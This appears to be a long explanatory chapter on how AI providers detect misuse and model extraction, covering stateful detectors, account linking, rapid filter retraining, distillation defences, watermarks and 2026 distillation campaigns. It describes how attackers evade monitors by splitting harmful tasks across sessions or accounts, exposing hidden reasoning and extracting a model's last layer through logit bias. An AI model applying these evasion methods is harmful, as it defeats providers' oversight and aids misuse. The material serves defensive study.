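*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made detection less dependent on accounts by comparing each query with queries from all users. Comparing raw images would have been too slow, since checking one against a million took 23 minutes on the researchers' server. Blacklight instead stores a fingerprint of each image. It cuts the image into overlapping segments, runs each through a one-way hash, a function whose output is practically impossible to reverse, and keeps 50 of the resulting hashes. Near-identical images share most of their hashes, and a program can look up matches quickly even in a large collection.

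Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries. It rejects matching queries instead of banning accounts, so a mistake does less harm to an innocent user, and an attacker gains little by switching accounts. None of the attacks succeeded in the researchers' main tests, but later attacks have bypassed Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026). *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes this kind of weakness to comparing queries one pair at a time, which an adaptive attacker can exploit by controlling how similar the queries are.

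Researchers have also proposed stateful defences against model extraction, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

### What changes with text

An attack on an image classifier has to end with a picture that still looks like the original, so many of its queries resemble each other. A jailbreak can be completely reworded, and the new version may not share a single phrase with the old one, so fingerprints of the wording mainly catch copied text. Programs that detect plagiarism and spam have long used fingerprints this way, and Li and colleagues adapted the technique from them.

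Legitimate text can also be repetitive. Suppose the travel agency's program sends a 1,000-token system prompt with every 30-token question, and a detector hashes every run of 20 tokens. Of the 1,011 runs in each request, 981 (97%) lie entirely within the system prompt. Two requests with unrelated questions would therefore share about 48 of their 50 hashes. The detector could ignore the system prompt, but it would still struggle with a business that puts thousands of similar invoices through one template. Image detectors have the same problem with stills from a CCTV camera, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* points out.

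Detectors can compare requests using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This can reveal a reworded attack, but it also groups thousands of harmless requests about cheap flights to Lisbon. Similarity is therefore weak evidence of abuse unless some of the similar requests are also suspicious.

### Tasks split into harmless parts

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on harmful questions that a model had split into innocent-looking ones. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of only 0.60 on these prompts, compared with 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89 respectively.

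Showing a classifier the user's latest prompts helps, but most of those prompts can be harmless. If one prompt in 20 belongs to an attack, the last 50 contain only two or three. The researchers kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they were, and had a model read them together. This raised Llama 3 70B's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms with every classifier they tried.

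A correct flag can also come too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, most of them partly or wholly simulated. They checked whether the first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attacker's goal was completed. In one transcript, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come too late to stop the data from being sent.

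Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful tasks that had been split up from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at flagging the harmful tasks within the right period. A provider that relied on that score could record many attacks it had expected to stop.

### Tasks split across accounts

A record of each user's prompts doesn't help much if an attacker divides the task among several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested this with hacking exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026). One model supervised a group of stronger agents, none of which received the whole task. The supervisor couldn't solve any of the exercises by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught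 earlier kinds of attack.

The researchers' own monitor gives each request a suspicion score and an embedding, then assigns it to the most similar cluster of earlier requests from any account. When a cluster has accumulated enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The monitor compares each new request only with the centre of each cluster, so with a million stored requests in 5,000 clusters, it makes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. It added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

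In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false positive rate, the standard monitor caught 55%. This is a useful improvement, but the new monitor would still disrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. The new monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and on a real service harmless conversations probably outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to one.

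Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its internal scores. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers often reused variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts. Unlike image attacks, text attacks don't require this repetition.

### Clustering conversations after the fact

Providers can also look for patterns in stored conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. For each conversation, a model summarises aspects such as the task the user requested, and the system converts one of these summaries into an embedding. It then groups the embeddings using *k*-means, which repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres and recalculates the centres. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad group, such as "writing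 assistance", to a narrower one, such as people writing dark comedies.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's output, describes Clio's privacy protections. The summarising model is instructed to leave out personal details. The system discards clusters with few users or conversations (for example, fewer than 50 conversations), and another model checks the remaining summaries for leaks.

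A minimum cluster size protects the privacy of somebody with a rare illness, but also hides an attacker with only 20 unusual conversations. Clustering is therefore better at finding large operations than isolated ones. When analysts do find a suspicious cluster, they still need more identifiable records to work out which accounts to ban.

### How Anthropic found real operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows how four of its investigations began and what had already happened by then.

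| Operation | What prompted the investigation | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside researchers | A radio station was broadcasting the material daily |
| Fake grassroots political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | The posts were online but had reached no real audience |
| A platform giving virologists covert access to AI models | A biology classifier blocked a grant application | The platform already served dozens of researchers |
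| Guidance software for rockets and missiles in Yemen | An internal investigation into suspected weapons work | The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |

Anthropic caught some operations earlier, including a commercial surveillance platform still in its pilot stage. Stolen API keys seem to have given attackers more time. One criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't shut it down.

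Several of these operations would be hard to detect from individual exchanges. In an Iranian malware case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work across smaller sessions. The Yemeni group also divided its work so that no single session revealed its full purpose.

A dating-app company used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. The company deceived users by advertising the personas as real people, but nothing in the conversations revealed this.

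Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and it rarely reports both when the misuse began and when it was discovered. The cases show that detection can come weeks late, but not how long it usually takes or how many operations it misses.

### Linking accounts and banning them

Banning one account achieves little if its owner has others. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A program sent the requests in fixed batches, each asking for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. An unusual prompt structure like this can link accounts with different names and addresses.

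Network evidence can connect accounts too. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit point in two Chinese surveillance cases, and traced a reseller's logins to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. Timing can also suggest a link, such as when accounts are opened together or always become active within minutes of each other. So can a shared payment card, but separate cards don't prove that the owners are different, because large resellers may use stolen cards.

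One match is rarely enough. Investigators can combine several with Bayes' rule:

final odds = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂

Each *L* is how many times more likely a match is if the accounts have the same owner than if they don't. Suppose the odds that two accounts on a service share an owner are 1 to 100,000. If accounts with the same owner are 200 times more likely to share a VPN exit point, that match raises the odds only to 1 to 500. If the accounts also share a rare prompt template, and that match is 5,000 times more likely with one owner, the odds become 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The calculation assumes that the two matches are independent, so it would be badly wrong if the accounts belonged to strangers who had followed the same online tutorial recommending both the VPN and the template.

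When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require customers to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This makes replacement accounts harder to open, but criminals can sometimes get past identity checks. One group in Anthropic's report captured login sessions at other services after victims had completed genuine identity checks.

A banned operator may also return quickly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virology platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. After a ban, Anthropic often builds detectors for the group's behaviour, which can recognise the same work under a new name. If the abuse came through a customer's stolen key, the provider should revoke the key and warn the customer instead of closing the account.

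### Rapid response

Monitoring can also help a provider improve its filters. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes retraining a filter soon after a new jailbreak appears, instead of trying to build one that stops every attack in advance. The developer may have only a few examples, so a model generates many variations to train the filter on. In the paper's tests, this substantially reduced the success of both the jailbreaks covered by the retraining and unfamiliar ones, while refusals of harmless prompts rose modestly.

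The benefit of retraining a filter depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices the attack. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds 1,000 times a day, and the provider takes ten days to find it and one more to retrain the filter. The jailbreak will succeed 11,000 times before the new filter is ready. Retraining twice as fast would prevent 500 of those successes, while finding the jailbreak twice as fast would prevent 5,000. *Rapid Response* lists real-time jailbreak detection among the problems that need more research.

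Anthropic has responded similarly to real attacks. For example, it trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. It has also used the weapons cases in its threat report to improve its safeguards, and recently launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### Privacy, retention and other providers

A large provider can afford to store the data for stateful detection. An embedding of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 KB, so 100 million requests a day would need about 410 GB, or 12 TB for 30 days. Privacy is a more serious objection, because the provider has to keep records of everyone's requests to find the few that belong to an attack. One-way hashes reveal less than stored conversations, but investigators can't read a hash to decide whether a flag was correct. Deleting records sooner protects customers but makes slow attacks harder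 to detect.

Under a zero-retention contract, a classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare its content with that of the previous week's requests. The virology platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were doing, and they continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic concluded that providers need to retain some data and check accounts and institutions to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

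A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to refuse to let an API provider store its requests. The provider could instead keep only a count of each account's flagged requests, if the contract allows it. It could then detect an account that keeps triggering filters, but not one whose harmless-looking requests add up to something dangerous.

Attackers can also spread their activity across providers. The virology platform sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, and the dating-app company used models from several providers for different jobs. Each provider then has only part of the evidence. Sharing information helps, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operation showed, but providers have to do it without exposing innocent customers. They also have nothing to share about models that attackers run on their own computers.

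## Model extraction and limits on what the API returns

An attacker who wants a powerful model that no provider can monitor may try to extract one, either by recovering its parameters or by imitating its behaviour. Recovery yields the provider's own parameters or a mathematical equivalent. An imitation has different parameters and only needs to give similar answers, like the small model that a company trained on a hundred thousand recipes it had bought. Providers can protect parameters by returning fewer exact numbers, but this does much less against imitation because paying customers still have to receive answers.

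### Exact scores

Research on extraction through commercial APIs goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who studied services that returned a prediction together with a precise confidence score. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. Suppose the travel agency sells access to a model that rates hotels:

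score = *a* × stars + *b* × distance + *c*

The agency keeps *a*, *b* and *c* secret. Each exact score gives a customer one equation in these unknowns, so three suitable answers determine all three. A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable answers are enough. The same is true if the service converts the score into a probability with the function σ, because anyone can reverse σ.

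If the agency returned only "recommended" or "not recommended", each answer would carry at most one bit of information. A score with 16 significant digits, which Amazon's service provided, can carry about 53 bits.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model in their own account on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. In separate experiments on models that sort inputs into several classes, copying from labels alone took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as copying with confidence scores. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries to a customer's model, removing the scores would have raised the cost of a copy from about 13 cents to $13.

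Rounding the scores helped less than removing them. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not protect these models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only labels.

Rounding also affects honest customers who need to set a strict threshold. If a fraud detector scores one payment 0.997 and another 0.9995, both scores round to 1.00 at two decimal places. The customer can no longer block the second payment without blocking the first.

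### One layer of a production model

A large language model has billions of parameters and is far from linear, so nobody can recover it by solving a few equations. Its last layer is an exception. The rest of the model reduces the text so far to a list of *h* hidden numbers, *g*, and the last layer multiplies them by a table of weights, *W*, to produce a logit for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

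*z* = *W* · *g*

This step is linear, and *h* is much smaller than *l*. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, 4,096 hidden numbers determine 32,000 logits. The logits therefore can't vary independently, much as a list of hotel prices in three currencies has three columns but only one column's worth of information. Someone with enough exact logits can work out how many hidden numbers there are and then recover the table itself.

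Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that a model's last layer can be extracted through a commercial API. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The recovered layers were equivalent to the originals up to a change of coordinates, but did not give the exact weights. They also found the exact number of hidden values in gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

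The last layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA example, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, about 131 million, or less than 2% of a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract the next layer and no immediate practical harm from the extraction of this one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies how to recover entire models in theory, but for a much simpler class that includes the hidden Markov models used in early language processing.

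The attack used the log-probabilities that the API returned for the most likely tokens, together with logit bias, a feature that let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive, with measures like those the researchers had suggested. The researchers' suggestions included refusing requests that use both features at once, since the attack cost ten times as much without the combination. A provider could also replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, or add noise to the logits.

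Each of these changes removes something useful to honest developers. Logit bias can restrict a model's answers to a fixed set of options, which a list of banned tokens can only partly do. Without log-probabilities, a developer can't use a hosted model as a classifier with an adjustable threshold.

### What a student learns from text

Restricting the probabilities an API returns does little to prevent model copying. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied image classifiers with and without the original's probabilities. Using the probabilities raised the copy's agreement with the original by at most three percentage points.

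In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. Suppose the teacher answers a question *q* with the tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₜ. Training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ log *P*(*rᵢ* | *q*, *r*₁, …, *rᵢ*₋₁)

where *P* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, and the sum covers every token in the answer. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.7. A 500-token answer therefore contains 500 small lessons in what the teacher would write next, and the student needs no access to the teacher's own probabilities.

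Every answer a student model trains on shows it the original model's tone and layout, but very few contain any particular fact. This may explain the results of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the students did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. One student's explanation of a machine learning method matched ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but was completely wrong.

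Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of one factual test, the student models approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need a very large and varied collection of answers, and that developers would gain more from building better base models. They collected their broad training data from publicly posted conversations, so no limit on their own API accounts would have stopped them.

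Later work on reasoning models makes imitation look more useful. These models write out their working before they answer, and this reasoning trace shows a student model how to reach the answer as well as what it is. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics in several ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

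The researchers explain this with pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a student model never solves some problem, and distillation raises its chance to 2% per attempt. A test that allows one attempt would barely show the change, but over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Reinforcement learning can then reward those rare successes and make them more frequent, which it couldn't do when the student never succeeded.

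The two studies are compatible, because Gudibande and colleagues measured students straight after imitation, mostly on broad abilities, while Javaheri and colleagues trained theirs further on problems with checkable answers. That further training can make occasional correct answers reliable, but it is hard to apply to a model that tutors history, because no program can mark most essays. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their resources limited the combined training to students with up to 3 billion parameters. They expect similar results for coding, which also has checkable answers. If they are right, a provider whose model is valued for mathematics or coding has little reason to be reassured by "style without substance".

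### Hidden reasoning

Many providers protect their models' reasoning by returning only a summary of it or by encrypting it. Summaries looked like effective protection in tests that stopped after distillation. But when Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, students trained on the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning, because the summaries kept most of what was useful for training.

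A provider could cut the summary further, but the final answer may contain the same information. For example, leaving steps out of a proof harms both a mathematician who asks for it and somebody collecting proofs to train a model, because both need every step.

Hiding reasoning also makes answers harder to check. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that visible reasoning helps people see how a model reached its answer and gives them more reason to trust it. If the travel assistant books the wrong connection, visible reasoning could help its developer find out whether it misread the timetable or misunderstood the customer. But returning summaries instead of raw reasoning can also keep passwords and API keys in that reasoning from leaking.

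### Altered answers

Some defences leave the reasoning visible but try to make it bad training material. As the teacher model generates text, antidistillation sampling uses a stand-in for the student model to estimate which tokens would be least useful to learn from. It then makes the teacher more likely to generate those tokens where they are still plausible.

Javaheri and colleagues altered the teacher model at three strengths, which reduced its accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After distillation, students of the altered teachers did worse than a student of the unaltered teacher, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings had almost caught up. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but only because the teacher itself performed very badly.

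Even the mildest setting makes the model considerably worse for customers. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a 10% relative loss in accuracy means nine more wrong answers. Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports cases in which the final answer was correct but the reasoning had become incoherent, with meaningless tokens and mixed languages.

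In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite the teacher model's reasoning. This cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. The teacher's accuracy rose, by about 22% on the harder set.

That improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a leading provider. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter about 120 billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. It would also pay for a second model to process every answer, and customers who check the reasoning would get a version designed to be poor training data. Ma and colleagues tested students trained by distillation alone, so it is unknown whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

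### Watermarks as evidence

A watermark may help a provider show later that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. Ma and colleagues added an arbitrary association between two pieces of text to 10% of the teacher model's reasoning traces. A student model trained on those traces tends to learn the association, so the provider can test a suspected copy by giving it one piece of text and checking whether it produces the other.

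They compared this with four earlier methods. The table shows results for a student model with 8 billion parameters, using 5 and then 20 test questions. Without a watermark, the teacher model's accuracy was 88.8%.

| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Copies detected (5 / 20 questions) | False alarms (5 / 20 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 94% / 100% | 76% / 100% |
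| Hidden signal in token probabilities | 69.0% | 1% / 6% | 2% / 16% |
| Preference for certain tokens | 71.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Inserted message | 88.8% | 77% / 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Planted association (Ma and colleagues) | 91.0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2% |

The synonym method detected nearly every copy, but it is useless as evidence because it flagged models that had copied nothing almost as often. Two of the other methods lowered the teacher's accuracy by 18 to 20 percentage points and were still barely detectable in this student. The planted association did best overall, and it remained after three attempts to remove it, all of which made the student worse at mathematics.

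A false alarm rate of 2% could still be too high to justify an accusation. If a provider tests 1,000 models and ten of them are copies, it would expect to identify all ten and wrongly accuse about 20 others. The measured rates also come from 100 trials with different questions on the same few models, so they don't show how often unrelated models would be wrongly flagged as copies.

Even a correct detection suggests only that a model learned from the provider's outputs, not how its developer got them. Customers post a great deal of AI-generated text online, and another company's model could pick up the watermark by training on public web pages. The provider also needs access to the suspected copy, which it won't have if the copier keeps the model private. The watermark affects honest customers too, because one trace in ten contains an irrelevant association, and any model distilled with permission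 inherits it.

### Unusual queries

PRADA is an early stateful detector designed to protect classifiers from model extraction. Juuti and colleagues assumed that an honest customer's inputs vary naturally, while a program trying to copy the model generates artificial inputs at controlled distances from earlier ones to learn as much as possible from each.

For every new image, PRADA finds the most similar earlier image from the same customer that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between them. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and checks whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

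*W* = (Σ *aᵢx*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, *x̄* is their average, and the constants *aᵢ* come from the values expected from a normal distribution. *W* is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. Artificial images tend to produce a spike at one distance, which lowers *W*, and PRADA reports an attack when *W* falls below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms in simulations of honest customers using a model that reads handwritten digits. It detected two attacks within 130 queries and a third, much slower one after 5,560. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four but raised many false alarms on sequences of photos of the same sign, which a camera in an approaching car would send.

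With those sequences excluded, the false positive rate at 0.94 was 0.1% for each block of 50 queries. A customer who sends 6,000 images has 120 blocks, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰, or about 11%. PRADA also has to store up to about 30 MB of each customer's images.

Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew PRADA's test could avoid detection by adding three to ten times as many queries, and acknowledged that spreading queries over enough accounts would defeat it. PRADA's more basic weakness is that it assumes copiers use artificial inputs. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable for detecting later attacks that copy a classifier's general behaviour, including one that sends ordinary images from other public collections.

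The assumption fits language models even less well. Someone buying recipes to train a model can send the same questions as someone writing a cookbook. Legitimate requests built from one template may also have distances between them that are far from normally distributed.

### Karchmer's theorem

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) shows that, if a standard assumption in cryptography holds, there are some models for which no better test could replace PRADA.

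Karchmer's theorem concerns observational defences, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. A defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors before they can reconstruct the model. The theorem applies to models that can be represented by a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions about the input) of reasonable size. For these models, no efficient observational defence that satisfies a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

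The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which gives the example of a biologist who has to run her experiments in a public laboratory. She wants to choose experiments that teach her how a molecule behaves, while onlookers who see every experiment and result learn no more than they would from random ones. Canetti and Karchmer proved that this is possible for decision trees. In Karchmer's later paper, the extractor is the biologist and the provider's detector is the onlooker.

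Both results depend on the difficulty of a problem called learning parity with noise. Suppose a secret consists of some positions in a string of bits, such as the first and third. For each random string, you learn whether the bits in those positions add up to an odd or even number. With *n* bits, about *n* suitable answers are enough to work out the secret, much as three exact scores were enough to work out the hotel model. But if a small share of the answers are wrong at random, the answers contradict each other, and nobody knows a fast way to find the secret in a long string. Karchmer assumes that the problem stays hard even for algorithms that get far more time than cryptographers usually allow.

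Under this assumption, the extractor's queries look random to any efficient program that doesn't know how the extractor chose them. A detector that flagged them much more often than truly random queries could be used to solve the parity problem quickly. If the problem has no fast solution, the detector must flag both kinds of query at about the same rate, so it either lets the extractor through or blocks honest customers whose queries really are random.

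This doesn't prove that language models are impossible to protect, because nobody has shown that a large language model is equivalent to a decision tree of manageable size, and its customers send meaningful text instead of random bits. The theorem also covers only defences that analyse queries. A provider can still check who is paying, link accounts through network evidence, or limit how much anyone can buy. Altering the answers won't necessarily prevent extraction, though, because Canetti and Karchmer also describe a version in which the learner can detect tampering if she has some correct examples from elsewhere.

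## Distillation campaigns against commercial models

Karchmer's theorem covers only defences that analyse queries. When providers have traced large-scale copying to particular companies, they have relied heavily on other evidence, such as shared payment methods, network addresses and the timing of requests. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all described distillation campaigns against American models, and most accusations were against Chinese AI companies. Almost every published figure comes from the accusers, and outsiders can check very few.

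### The accusations of February 2026

TechInformed reports that in a memo of 12 February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 reasoning model, was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and disguising where its requests came from. OpenAI had opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after R1 came out in January 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI also complained about other Chinese providers and university laboratories.

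A day later, Google disclosed that it had disrupted a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Google as saying that such attacks do not typically put average users at risk. Anthropic raises the broader concern that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Most of the activity concerned reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers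 to produce scores for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution. It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched similar metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. In MiniMax's case, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also noticed that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. That alone is weak evidence of copying, because a reseller's ordinary customers would also switch quickly to a better model. The metadata could be much stronger evidence, but only Anthropic and whoever it shares the data with can examine it.

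Anthropic also has a policy interest. It supports US export controls on advanced chips, and it argued in the same post that Chinese developers' rapid progress isn't evidence that the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. This may be true, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved any model.

Some reactions were mocking. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes "How the turn tables" in its headline. Critics have long complained that AI companies train their models on other people's writing without permission. That history may make people less sympathetic to Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

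### The accusations of September 2026

In its September threat report, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies, and over 23 million in the same period to Moonshot AI. It also attributed over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million in 17 days to Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai), and over 400,000 in 20 days to Xiaomi. Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

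These counts don't directly measure how much training data the companies collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, so some of the traffic also served those customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. The relaying also harmed customers, because their requests included company documents and working login credentials that they probably didn't know were going to Anthropic.

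The US government made its own accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies say that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

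The agencies say in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't have helped to train the original R1. The list for Moonshot AI includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Neither problem disproves the main accusation, but readers can't examine the intelligence behind it, so mistakes in the parts they can check are a reason for caution.

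OpenAI described another campaign on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company first noticed a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw about 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The cluster of suspicious users had grown to over 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The attackers had manipulated conversations to expose the model's protected reasoning. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI stressed that they did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations.

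OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. As Johnson points out, OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution, and it declined to share more "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot AI for comment, but the article includes no reply. OpenAI's caution is understandable because the evidence could help future attackers avoid detection, but it leaves Moonshot AI without specific evidence to respond to.

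### Requests per account

Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts). OpenAI's figures average about four requests per user (16,000 requests from 4,000 users).

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Period | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February disclosure | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Not stated | About 670 |
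| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 270 |
| Moonshot AI, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | About 56 |
| OpenAI's July campaign | About 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Two days | About 4 |

All of these averages are far below ordinary API limits. Even at Alibaba's peak, the average account sent one request every 100 seconds, while a customer on Anthropic's Start tier can send Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests a minute. The travel agency's 10,000 questions a day are more than ten times the average Alibaba account's volume, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have stopped the agency.

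Tighter limits mainly increase the number of accounts that a copier needs. To make *A* exchanges in *D* days with a limit of *L* per account per day takes

accounts = *A* / (*L* × *D*)

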